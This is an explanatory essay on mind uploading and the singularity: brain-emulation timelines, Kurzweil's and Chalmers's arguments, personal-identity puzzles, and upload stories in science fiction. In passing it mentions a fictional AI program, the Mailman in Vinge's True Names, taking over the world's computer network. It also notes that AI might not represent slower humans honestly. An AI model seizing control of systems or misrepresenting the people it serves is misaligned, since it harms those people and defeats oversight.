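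Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for some of the work. It could trace neurons almost for free and design better experiments, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue instantly. djbinder divides the work after AGI into three stages:

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
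| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Technicians must scan a mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's, probably more than once |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Most of this work has to happen in order, because researchers can't use a mouse emulation as a test until they know the rules it should follow, and the human scan has to wait for the mouse emulation. The stages take 7 to 20 months in total. djbinder considers six months a very optimistic minimum and more than a year more realistic, while the estimate in the memo's summary is "several years".

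The scan is the easiest stage to speed up with money. djbinder estimates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A three-month scan would need four times as many of both. Even if robots did the laboratory work, people would still have to build the robots and tens of thousands of microscopes.

Learning the rules by which neurons change is the least certain stage, because djbinder doesn't know how many measurements it would take. A million would cost about $100 million, while a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheaper estimate for the scan. An AI might save months by replacing most of the experiments with simulations of the molecules in a synapse. Those simulations now cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment, and researchers would still need at least one batch of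 real neurons to check them.

The mouse tests are almost as uncertain. A missing molecule could force the team to scan another mouse, and a cautious team might want to test monkeys as well. djbinder also doubts that even a superintelligence could scan a living brain harmlessly, since it would have to extract petabytes of detail through tissue that scatters light. The physics makes this doubt plausible, but djbinder admits not having looked very hard for alternatives.

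The schedule also ends when the human scan is finished, so it leaves out the time needed to test whether the emulated person remembers their life and stays sane. An emulation running at five times normal speed would take about ten weeks to live through a year, and its makers might not notice a slow change in its personality any sooner.

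## Whether people would have to be uploaded to take part

AI could bring about a singularity without anyone being uploaded, but people might then only be able to watch. Kurzweil and Chalmers both expect humans who want to take part to leave most of their biology behind. Kurzweil includes this change in his definition of the singularity, whereas Chalmers argues that biological brains would be too slow for the world that follows.

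### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected the distinction between human and machine to disappear after the singularity. His timeline put uploading several years before the singularity.

| Date expected in 2005 | Development |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Microscopic robots, or nanobots, scan a living brain from the inside |
| 2029 | A machine passes the Turing test: in a text conversation, judges can't tell it from a person |
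| Early 2030s | $1,000 buys enough computing power and memory for an upload |
| End of the 2030s | Uploading works |
| 2045 | The singularity |

The order of the steps doesn't show that each one is required for the next. Christmas comes before New Year's Day every year, but New Year's Day doesn't depend on it. To find out whether Kurzweil's singularity depends on uploading, we have to look at how he arrived at 2045.

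Kurzweil estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, so 10 billion people have the equivalent of 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computers. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the power of all human brains combined, which he thought was a large enough change to be called a singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument, and the date appears to rest largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. Uploading isn't part of the calculation, so delaying it to 2100 would not change the 2045 date.

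In Kurzweil's timetable, uploading depends on human-level AI rather than the other way around. Before technicians can copy a brain, they have to know which details to record. For example, they need to know whether the shape of a molecule in a synapse matters or only the amount. Hanson hoped to avoid most of this by copying the parts without understanding the whole. Kurzweil thought that was possible in theory but unlikely to work in practice. He expected researchers to confirm their theory of the brain by building a machine that passes the Turing test, and only then to upload anyone.

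He also thought an upload would need 1,000 times the computing power and 100,000 times the memory of a machine merely as intelligent as a person, because it has to preserve the details of one individual.

Journalists have often confused Kurzweil's dates for uploading and the singularity. Live Science's conference report *The Singularity Is Near*, which borrowed the title of his book, opened with some futurists' belief that people will achieve digital immortality through mind uploading by 2045. That is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, not for uploading. TIME's 2011 cover had used the same year in its headline, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

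Since 2005, AI has kept to Kurzweil's timetable much better than brain scanning and emulation have. His date for a machine passing the Turing test looks reasonable, perhaps even late, but nobody has nanobots that can scan a brain. Even Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation, the late 2040s, is later than 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. If the singularity arrived on time, uploading would now probably come after it.

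### A link to the cloud

The merger Kurzweil predicts doesn't require anyone to scan a brain and run the copy. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he says it would happen through brain–computer interfaces, which he expects to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. The artificial part of a person's mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 the expansion would be millions-fold. He told Science Friday that he still expected the singularity in 2045, and described it as being able to "shift our awareness" between the brain and the cloud.

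According to a review in Publishers Weekly, Kurzweil also suggests in the 2024 book that it may one day be possible to transfer a person's memories and personality to a digital medium. This timing is much vaguer than the date he gave in 2005, and the definition of the singularity doesn't depend on such a transfer.

Some of his other remarks are less clear. In 2005 he wrote that as the artificial part of the mind came to do most of the thinking, we would have "effectively uploaded ourselves" without noticing the transfer. He considered this gradual change more important than sudden scanning and copying. Smith, a Times of Israel blogger, quotes a passage from the 2024 book in which people are "Freed from the enclosure of our skulls", which also sounds like uploading. If adding artificial neurons counts as uploading, a patient with a small memory implant would already be slightly uploaded. The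 merger would then require uploading, but only because the word would cover gradual additions as well as scanning and copying.

Even in Kurzweil's future, some people keep most of their biology. An imaginary character in his 2005 book, speaking from 2104, calls them "Mostly Original Substrate Humans". They seem to be a minority, but they live on after the singularity.

The more serious question is how long a linked brain could keep up. Kurzweil says that neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital hardware at several billion, which is about ten million times faster. Suppose a thought needs one second of processing in the cloud and another fifth of a second in the brain. If the cloud becomes a thousand times faster, the thought still takes 0.201 seconds, nearly all of it in the brain. The user could leave the brain out of most thoughts, but then it is hard to say why the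 artificial part is the user thinking rather than an AI working on the user's behalf.

### Keeping pace with the machines

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers describes four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolated humans would live apart from the machines, perhaps with one group inside a virtual world and the other outside it. He dislikes this option because people would be shutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. Humans who accepted inferiority would share a world with far more capable machines. He suspects that this would be unworkable because of the difference in speed, and that it would make human lives much less significant.

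That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. They could enhance their brains, but Chalmers expects biology to limit them. So in the long run they would probably have to replace the brain gradually or upload it, and then enhance the result.

This argument applies to people who want to match the machines, and many people may not want to. Someone can live well in a city without understanding its water supply or being as clever as its engineers. Humans might own property, vote and make the decisions they care about while AI systems handled the rest, much as clients rely on lawyers. Chalmers says it isn't obvious what a satisfying role for humans would be, but that doesn't show there isn't one. A client who thinks a million times more slowly than the lawyer can't supervise much, though, so unenhanced people could take part in this way only if the AI represented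 them honestly, which developers can't yet guarantee.

Uploading would also help the person less than the argument implies. An early upload would run at most five times faster than a living brain, by djbinder's figures. It would still have the limits of a human mind, and AI systems could outpace it almost as easily as they had outpaced the original person. To keep pace, the upload would have to enhance itself until its thinking worked in a completely different way.

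Chalmers thinks a person could survive even that, provided the changes came one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Children become adults through a similar series of small changes. But someone who uploads to see the future might gradually become a mind with no interest in it.

Chalmers's four options also arise only after superintelligent machines have arrived, so his argument can't show that uploading is a precondition for their arrival. At most, it shows that some people would need to be uploaded later.

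### Moravec's operation

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure for someone who decides to leave biology behind, and Chalmers later discussed a similar one.

In Moravec's version, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull. The surgeon scans the outermost few millimetres of the brain and records the signals passing through them. A computer then builds a simulation of that layer and adjusts it until its output matches the real tissue's. Next, the patient can hold down a button that replaces the tissue's signals with the simulation's, and compare the two. If anything feels different, the surgeon corrects the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the layer of tissue, and starts on the next one.

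When the surgeon has finished, the skull is empty and the patient's whole mind is running on the computer. The surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the computer to a new body.

The button can't show that a perfect simulation is conscious, although it can reveal a badly made one. If the simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not their consciousness has.

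Chalmers calls his version nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place, and then moves to another neuron. A computer outside the head might do the processing, connected to the brain by radio. The brain has 86 billion neurons, so one device that spent a second on each would need about 2,700 years, while a million devices could finish in a day. But a second is far too short if the devices have to learn how each neuron's connections change over days.

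Scanning and copying a brain skips the intermediate stages of Moravec's surgery, but the finished program could be identical. Anyone who thinks that Moravec's patient survives but the scanned patient dies must therefore believe that survival depends on how the program was made.

### Whether the upload would be you

Chalmers told the science writer Carl Zimmer that it isn't enough for an upload to be conscious. If the upload were somebody else, he said, that would be "Good for them, not so good for me". In *Brain Cuttings*, Zimmer (2011) also reports Chalmers's point that a person can't be a particular set of atoms, since neurons rebuild their molecules every day.

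Moravec drew a more radical conclusion from this kind of fact. He held that a person is a pattern, the process going on in their head and body, and that whatever preserves the process preserves the person. Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist" for similar reasons, compares himself to the shape water makes as it flows past rocks, which lasts although the water is always changing. He exaggerates when he writes that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but much of the brain's material does change while the person remains. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, presents uploading after brain preservation as "a cure for death".

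The pattern view is hardest to defend when the original survives, because the same pattern then exists in two places. If BioDave (the original) and DigiDave (the upload) are both Dave, they must be the same person, even if BioDave is eating breakfast while DigiDave is on a server in another country. Kurzweil imagines waking up to hear that technicians copied him overnight and no longer need his old body. He would object, and he concludes that the copy isn't him, which is awkward for a patternist because the copy has his pattern.

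He then sees that the same problem arises with gradual replacement. Moravec's operation also ends with an artificial mind and no biological one, so perhaps that patient has died too. But if replacing a brain bit by bit kills someone, ordinary metabolism might be killing everyone. Kurzweil never resolves the puzzle but says he remains a patternist.

Chalmers thinks the best defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies, and both halves keep working well. Parfit said that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but has the relation that matters for survival to both. Dave could survive as BioDave and DigiDave in the same way. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's property, and it gives BioDave little reason to accept being killed just because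 DigiDave is healthy.

On the bodily view, a person survives only if their living brain or body does. This makes the case of the surviving original easy, because only BioDave was ever Dave. Chalmers gives another example that seems to support this view. If someone kills you and spares a twin who matches you molecule for molecule, you are dead, even though your organisation still exists in the twin. Having the same pattern therefore can't be enough for survival. A defender of the pattern view can reply that the twin merely happens to match you, while an upload has your memories because you had them first.

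Gradual replacement is much harder for the bodily view to account for. Chalmers imagines a surgeon who replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave*ₙ* is the person after *n* months. Dave₁ clearly seems to be Dave. If each Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave too. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month Dave died. If the surgeon replaced one neuron at a time, they would have to say which neuron's replacement killed him.

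The bodily theorist's most plausible answer is that Dave doesn't die in any particular month. He might die gradually, just as removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, although no single grain makes the difference. The theorist can add that living tissue maintains itself and circuits don't, so the operation isn't just a faster kind of metabolism. But this answer implies that Dave₅₀, who goes to work and recognises his children, has only half survived, which is very hard to believe.

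Chalmers takes a position between these views. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure that they would survive having their whole brain replaced at once. He argues that a patient who stays conscious throughout a gradual upload has a single stream of consciousness, which is extremely strong evidence that the same person is still there.

But the operation could go faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why an instantaneous one would kill him. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship stays the same ship when carpenters replace its planks one at a time, but an identical ship built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, but he doubts how far the comparison goes, because the question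 about the ship may only be about how to use a word, and the question about Dave seems to be about more than that.

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added a complication to the ship of Theseus, in which someone saves the old planks and puts them back together. Suppose Moravec's surgeon does the same, keeping every layer of Dave's brain alive, reassembling the layers in the original skull, and waking him up. Dave's stream of consciousness has continued in the computer, but the man on the operating table has all of Dave's neurons and remembers his life just as well. Gradual uploading has now produced two candidates for being Dave, as scanning did. Chalmers could say that Dave is the one in the computer, because his stream of consciousness continued there. Even so, the operation seemed safe partly because the surgeon threw the old brain away, and it would be strange if Dave's survival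 depended on that.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of identity, a family that includes the pattern view, and 17 percent favoured a biological one. Respondents also considered a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Overall, 38 percent called this survival and 31 percent called it death. Supporters of the psychological view chose survival over death by 67 percent to 22, compared with 12 percent to 70 among supporters of the biological view. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, they asked about uploading itself, and about twice as many philosophers chose death as survival.

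Chalmers predicts that most people would stop worrying once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally. He is probably right, but this behavior wouldn't be evidence that people were right to stop worrying, because the friends and relatives would behave normally under all of these theories, including those on which they had died.

### Joining after the explosion

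Chalmers admits that gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime. People who die too soon could have their brains frozen, in the hope that technology developed after an intelligence explosion can revive or upload them. Reviving the brain would be like waking someone from a long coma. Uploading it would raise the same questions as any other scan, and doing both could produce another pair like BioDave and DigiDave.

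A superintelligent AI might reconstruct someone from medical scans, videos, letters and other people's memories. It would have to guess whatever nobody had recorded, like the language model trained on a diary, so even a convincing reconstruction could lack much of the person's past. Chalmers says his own strategy is to write about uploading, in case this encourages our successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

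For people who are counting on these methods, uploading depends on somebody or something else causing the intelligence explosion first.

The explosion also doesn't depend on who is right about identity. If the bodily view is correct, a thousand chip designers who let technicians scan and destroy their brains would all die. But if the scans were accurate, the uploads could still design chips, whether or not they were conscious. Fear of dying might put off most volunteers, but a company could make copies of one willing designer's upload, or train AI without uploading anyone.

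## From body swapping to uploading in fiction

Writers imagined moving minds into new bodies before computers existed and long before anyone predicted a singularity. Many of the early stories used surgery. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Identity Transfer* cites as a striking example Wardon Allan Curtis's "The Monster of Lake LaMetrie" (1899), about a man's brain transplanted into an elasmosaurus, an extinct marine reptile. In 1926 A. B. Cox wrote about a professor whose brain is transplanted into a cat, and a year later Edgar Rice Burroughs wrote about an old woman and a young woman whose brains are exchanged.

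Brain transplants are easy cases for a theory of personal identity because the brain itself moves to the new body and is never copied. People can therefore agree that Cox's professor survives as a cat, whether they think a person is a living brain or a pattern.

Exchanging minds without surgery is harder to explain, because something other than the brain has to move between bodies. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, writers justify it either by Cartesian dualism, the view that a mind or soul can exist apart from the body, or by a comparison with computers, in which the mind is software and the body is hardware. Although dualism sounds religious and the comparison sounds technical, both give the writer something that can leave one body and enter another.

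In A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, a 1945 magazine serial, the hero wakes up in a new body after being killed. The Encyclopedia calls the rationale "unclear", but readers hardly need one because the story follows the same man before and after his death. Larry Niven offered a biological mechanism in "Rammer" (1971), in which RNA from one man's body carries his personality into another.

In Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967), cloned bodies and transfer machines make the Hindu doctrine of reincarnation literally true, and a person's punishment may be to come back as an animal. The Encyclopedia treats this as a story about moving between bodies. In *Psipunk*, the novelist and mathematician Rucker (2007) counts it as an early upload story because he reads the characters as saving their minds as electronic data before loading them into new bodies. The difference matters because somebody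 could load a stored record of a mind into two bodies, even if the record existed for only a minute.

### Minds in machines

The first writers to put minds into machines were less confident that the whole person would be transferred. In "Ghost" (1943), by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, a supercomputer picks up only the final despair of a suicidally depressed person and then broadcasts it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* also lists Cordwainer Smith's "Think Blue, Count Two" (1963), in which a computer built around a mouse's brain carries the imprints of several human personalities. When a character asks whether the brain is dead, the answer is "No. Yes. Of course not. What do you mean? Who knows?" Frederik Pohl came much closer to the modern idea in "The Schematic Man" (1969), whose protagonist encodes himself as a computer program.

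Rucker wrote his novel *Software* in 1979 and 1980 and published it in 1982. In the novel, intelligent robots on the Moon want to make their designer, Cobb Anderson, immortal, so they eat his brain, analyse its contents, and put the result in control of a robot body. *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* (Rucker, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which Cobb wakes up and reasons that his brain was hardware, while his memories, habits, opinions and skills were software.

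Cobb feels that he is entirely inside the robot, but the computer running his mind is too big to fit in it, so an ice-cream truck carries the computer behind him. Rucker says people in 1980 had trouble imagining how small computers would soon become. The truck also makes Cobb less safe than he feels, since an attack on it could stop him thinking even if the robot were unharmed.

In 2007 Rucker named three earlier writers who had put minds into computers, including Zelazny and Pohl, and claimed only to be the first to upload one into a robot. By 2024 he was claiming to be the first to write about software immortality "in a semi-realistic way". The narrower 2007 claim is safer, because eating the brain, the scanning method in his fiction, isn't very realistic. Rucker has also written that copying a brain would be very hard because its information is held in the shapes of the cells, the balance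 of chemicals and the flow of electrical currents, rather than in digital form.

In *Software*, intelligent robots already exist when the story begins, and they do the uploading, so the book doesn't support the idea that uploading has to come before superhuman machines. HiLobrow's *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)* argues that the book is really about having a body, not about a singularity.

### Five conventions

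Uploading became so common in science fiction after 1981 that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "a virtual Cliché". Many of the later stories use conventions from older stories about transplants and new bodies. Each of the five conventions below is common, but few stories use all five.

| Convention | In a story | In a brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is a single thing that moves | A soul or a piece of software leaves one body and enters another | Technicians record the brain's structure and build a program from the record; nothing leaves the brain |
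| The original is gone | The old body is dead or empty | Scanning would probably destroy the brain, but technicians could run the record many times |
| The viewpoint never breaks | The character falls asleep in one body and wakes in another | The brain stops working before the scan, and the upload starts months or years later |
| The personality arrives intact | Friends soon recognise the character | Errors in modelling hormones or learning could change the person's temperament |
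| The move takes a moment | A flash, a jolt or a short operation | Chemical preparation takes weeks and scanning takes months, and then someone has to build and test the program |

The first convention causes most of the trouble because the other four follow easily from it. If the mind is a single thing that moves between bodies, it can be in only one place, so the old body must be empty. The mind also takes its point of view along and arrives whole, and there is no obvious reason for it to travel slowly. If a reader instead thinks of an upload as something built from a record, each of the other four conventions needs its own argument.

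Writers probably keep the conventions because they make stories easier to tell. In a realistic story, scanning the hero's brain would take months, with the brain kept in chemicals and thousands of microscopes photographing slices of it. In the film *Tron* (1982), a laser turns a man into data and later turns him back, which the Encyclopedia says "fudges the issue somewhat".

The convention about viewpoint is the hardest to notice. A writer who ends one chapter with a woman going into the scanner and begins the next with "she woke" has already decided, by using "she", that the upload is the same woman. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it would be.

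### When the original survives

The Australian writer Greg Egan has written several stories about the cases that these conventions hide. *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) opens with Paul Durham waking up in a sunny bedroom and slowly realising that he is a Copy, Egan's word for an upload. The original Durham is still alive, living in his flat and spending his money. The Copy thinks seventeen times more slowly than a living person and runs on a block of optical crystal in a basement, in a city he can't identify.

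Durham's four earlier Copies all shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. The fifth tries to do the same by putting on a virtual parachute and pulling the lever, but it comes off in his hand. He finds a note inside the pack from the original Durham, who has disabled the exit because he wants this experiment to last.

Egan invents statistics on how people react to waking as Copies. About 98 percent of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 percent of these choose to stop. So far, every Copy of a young and healthy volunteer has stopped. Both groups wake to much the same life, but the dying had little left to lose, while Durham's Copy has lost the body that the original Durham still enjoys.

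Before his scan in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, Durham reassures himself that he will still be outside the computer afterwards. He is right, but he will also wake up as the Copy. If the mind were a single thing that moved, there would be one correct answer about where he would end up. Instead, both men remember deciding to be scanned, and only the Copy has to live in the simulation.

In *Attempting Immortality*, a study of Egan's novel, Farnell (2000) points out that the Copy and the original begin to diverge as soon as the Copy is conscious. Farnell also discusses a Copy called Peer, who alters his mind and memories so often that he becomes, in Egan's words, an "endless series of people". By the end, hardly anything remains of David Hawthorne, the man he used to be. Even a perfect upload might therefore not give the original person a long life.

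Durham also runs a Copy out of order, jumping ahead ten seconds and then computing the missing moments backwards. The Copy's experience seems continuous. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan admits that the jump would almost certainly be impossible, because the computer would have to work out the missing moments first. He also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, since the Copy's starting state fixes how it will end up. He included them to dramatise the idea that the order of the computation shouldn't affect what the Copy experiences. If he is right about that, an upload's memory of an unbroken life is very weak evidence of what happened to the brain or the computer.

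### A narrator who was never the brain

Egan (1995) used the viewpoint to mislead the reader in an earlier story, *Learning to Be Me*, first published in 1990. Nearly everyone in the story has had a small computer called the jewel in their skull since childhood. The jewel receives the same sensations as the brain, and a device called the teacher compares their thoughts and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons hand control of the body to the jewel, leave the brain running for a week to check that the two still agree, and then discard the brain.

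Nobody maps the neurons to make the jewel, so it isn't a brain emulation. The teacher trains it by correcting its mistakes, which is closer to how developers train an AI.

The narrator doubts that a jewel could feel what he feels. As a student he writes that "software" is only a new word for "soul", and his philosophy tutor marks the passage as irrelevant. Later he tries to reassure his wife, Daphne, by asking what percentage of her brain a machine could replace before she stopped being herself. Chalmers makes the same argument with Dave's monthly operations. Daphne calls it a cliché and says she is still scared to death. She goes through with the switch anyway, but the narrator runs away from the hospital.

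Eventually he books another appointment. Two months before it, he decides to order apples and watches his hands order pineapples instead. He thinks the jewel has taken over, then realises that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, so nothing is correcting his thoughts any more, and he has never controlled the body.

The brain goes ahead with the operation, and the jewel wakes up in control of the body. He is too frightened to imitate the brain properly, yet nobody intervenes. He later guesses that the hospital found the mismatch, deleted the record, and destroyed the brain because it was the only witness.

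The same "I" narrates this story from the age of six until after the operation, yet a man dies, after a week of being unable to move or speak. The jewel and the brain had been thinking separately for two months, so the dead man was more than an earlier stage of the narrator. Matthews (2023), in *Supercedure*, a chapter on posthuman minds in fiction, presents the ending as a successful move. He says that after the switch the protagonist is content with his immortality, despite not knowing what it felt like to be "his former self".

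The narrator suspects that hospitals stop checking after a week because a brain ages and a jewel doesn't, so the two would soon diverge. A real emulation could likewise pass a short test and diverge later, and if the scan had destroyed the brain, its makers would have nothing to compare it with.

In Rachel Swirsky's "Grand Jeté" (2014), which Matthews also discusses, the original is still alive after her mind is copied. A dying girl called Mara agrees to let her father scan her brain and give her mind to an artificial girl. The new girl remembers being Mara and feels that she is the real one, but their experiences have already begun to differ, and the new girl ends up preferring tragic ballets to comic ones.

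### What arrives

Egan's Copies start out with the right personality. Justina Robson was more doubtful in *Silver Screen* (1999). Anjuli O'Connell, a psychiatrist for AIs on an orbital station, finds her old friend Roy Croft dead. He had tried to upload his consciousness (Kirkus Reviews, 2005). The Encyclopedia describes the result as a "disconcerting amalgam" of unchanging human memories and an alien machine mind, and the novel as a rare case of intelligent dissent from the usual upload story. In a review reposted by Broderick (2000), Jonathan Strahan wrote that Roy's fate raises a question he had often had when reading Egan, which is why people imagine that uploading "wouldn't fundamentally change us".

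Robson went further in a later interview with Petersen (*Justina Robson 2004*), saying she had come to think that people "are NOT like robots or software". She suggested that a complex creature needs a self to set priorities among the conflicting demands of its many internal systems. If that is right, memories without a body to look after would lack much of what made someone a person. An emulation's simulated body would partly meet this objection if it could get hungry and tired.

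The objection is more damaging to another of Rucker's ideas, the lifebox. In his 1986 story "Soft Death", a gadget spends a couple of weeks asking a man about his life and linking his answers. Rucker has argued that saving a person's memories might be enough if the links between them survive, because the links capture how the person moves from one thought to the next. He thinks large language models have brought the lifebox closer. But a lifebox can draw only on what its owner said or wrote, so it is a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

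In Dennis Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, the makers of an upload deliberately alter his personality. Matthews describes how a man named Bob becomes the software that controls a space probe, with a switch that suppresses strong emotion so that he stays sane. When he turns the suppression off, he feels all at once everything that has been bothering him since he woke up. He finds that he makes some decisions better without emotion but needs it to keep his drive and conscience.

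### Living on someone else's computer

A hero who swaps bodies can usually walk away in the new one, but an upload depends on whoever owns the computer. Several writers have made this dependence the main difficulty of life after uploading. In Egan's *Permutation City*, even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than living people, and the poor join "slow clubs" that run slower still. That figure is not extravagant, since the Fudan University simulation ran even slower with simplified neurons.

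*Silver Screen* has a similar problem in its courtroom plot, where the station's AI, 901, seeks recognition as a person. Monsen (2006) notes that the AI's survival seems to depend on whether it can leave its owners' machines. Winning the case would not help much if the company could still switch off the hardware.

In Rucker's *Juicy Ghosts*, a dead woman named Mary wakes up in a virtual city run by the company Skyhive. The storage is free, and a friend has promised her a cloned body. When she goes exploring, another resident greets her with "Welcome to the labor pool". Hanson had imagined uploads who agreed to be copied and then worked to pay for their hardware, but Mary didn't know she would have to work.

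The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–23) has a similar plot. Molenski explains in *Imagining the Digital Afterlife* that its premise is a new technology that lets people upload their minds to computers. Uploading destroys the brain, so the series keeps the convention that the original is gone, and a teenage girl can treat the upload who messages her as her dead father. But the company that scanned him has secretly kept him running as a worker, and the uploads in the series deteriorate as they work.

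## How uploading became part of the singularity story

Rucker's *Software* includes uploading but no singularity, and Good described an intelligence explosion that did not involve uploading. Writers began to combine the two ideas in the 1980s but never agreed on which comes first, and six well-known works arrange them quite differently.

| Work | What causes the great change | What uploading does |
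|---|---|---|
| *True Names* (Vernor Vinge, 1981) | A program and two hackers gain superhuman power through a network | Lets one hacker outlive her body |
| *Marooned in Realtime* (Vinge, 1986) | People raise their own intelligence | Nothing definite; it is one guess about where everyone went |
| *The Cassini Division* (Ken MacLeod, 1998) | Uploaded people speed up and improve their minds | Starts the singularity |
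| *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (Cory Doctorow, 2003) | Technology ends scarcity and death; there is no superintelligence | Provides a backup in case of death |
| *Accelerando* (Charles Stross, 2005) | Computing grows until machines turn planets into processors | Comes before the largest change and lets people live through it |
| *Transcendence* (film, 2014) | An uploaded scientist improves himself | Starts the singularity |

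### Vinge's two stories

The hackers in *True Names* use brain-wave terminals to experience the world's computer network as a dream of castles and magic. Somebody called the Mailman is taking over the network. He answers messages only after long delays, so the hackers suspect he isn't on Earth. Two of them, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, take control of enough computing power to fight him, and for a few minutes they become far more intelligent than any human.

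Erythrina later works out that the Mailman was a program. A team at the National Security Agency had written its core about ten years earlier to protect computer systems, and somebody left a copy running after the agency cancelled the project. The program needed hours of computing to produce a few seconds of awareness, so in several years it had been aware for only fifteen or twenty hours. If "several" means three, its thinking was roughly 1,500 times slower than a person's.

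Erythrina is really Debby Charteris, an old woman who has had a stroke and can't concentrate as she used to. She has adapted the Mailman's core program to hold a human personality, and she moves a little more of herself into it each time she visits the network. She expects to live on there when her body dies. Uploading comes last in this story and depends on an AI that somebody else built.

*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) includes the method from Vinge's novella among several possible ways of moving a mind into a computer. In Moravec's summary, the old woman writes a new routine for each ability she loses. He leaves out the Mailman's program, so the upload no longer seems to need an AI.

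The dying Charteris also had a different reason for wanting to upload than Moravec did. Moravec was troubled by "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken in every area" by superintelligent machines, and he thought people would miss all the interesting developments unless they kept up with the technology of thought. This already connects the two ideas in the modern way, with machines becoming superintelligent and people uploading themselves to join in.

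Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, a year after *True Names* came out. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes this recollection and his January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. In the article, he presented the singularity partly as a problem for novelists. He thought anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

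In *Marooned in Realtime* Vinge found another solution. His characters miss the singularity because they are inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stops. They come out fifty million years in the future to an Earth without people, and argue about whether aliens, pollution or nuclear war killed everyone. In his introduction to *Singularities*, Raulerson (2013) quotes the explanation Vinge favours. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, and by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal they could state without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but no ordinary human could have understood them.

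The cause here is intelligence amplification, and the passage doesn't mention uploading. Raulerson suggests that people perhaps turned their consciousness into software and beamed themselves into space, or else evolved into a bodiless universal mind. Uploading is a natural guess because it would explain why nobody left a body behind, but Vinge chose not to solve the mystery.

Vinge did not add uploading to his routes to the singularity in later years. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* matched each route with stories, and uploading was not among the routes. He chose Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko" for an Internet that becomes intelligent, and Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" and his own "Bookworm, Run!" for intelligence amplification. He mentioned *Accelerando* only as an example of a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years, as opposed to a "hard takeoff", which might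 take less than 100 hours.

### The Extropians

The Extropians, a small libertarian movement that formed in California around the philosopher Max More, discussed both uploading and the singularity throughout the 1990s. They named themselves after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, and believed that technology could remove almost every limit on human life. More and a friend printed fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* describes a mixture of machine intelligence, uploading, life extension and space exploration. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists a review of Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue. Moravec and the novelist Gregory Benford later wrote for the magazine, and in 1994 it published Hanson's article about what would happen if uploads came first.

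*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, written by Hibbert, Eder and other members of the movement, has separate entries for uploading and the singularity. The uploading entry proposes replacing neurons one by one with tiny computers. According to the entry, the name comes from moving a file to a computer with more capacity, and "downloading" went out of use because nobody would want to move to a worse machine.

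The entry on the singularity, by Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, describes a feedback loop. A new technology such as agriculture supports more people, more people have more ideas, and the next technology arrives sooner. Physical limits will eventually slow this down, so there must be a time when progress is fastest, which Eder and McCluskey call the singularity. They then give Vinge's different meaning and cite *Marooned in Realtime*. David Krieger wrote the entry on uploading. Neither entry mentions the other's subject, but anyone who read the whole list would have come across both ideas.

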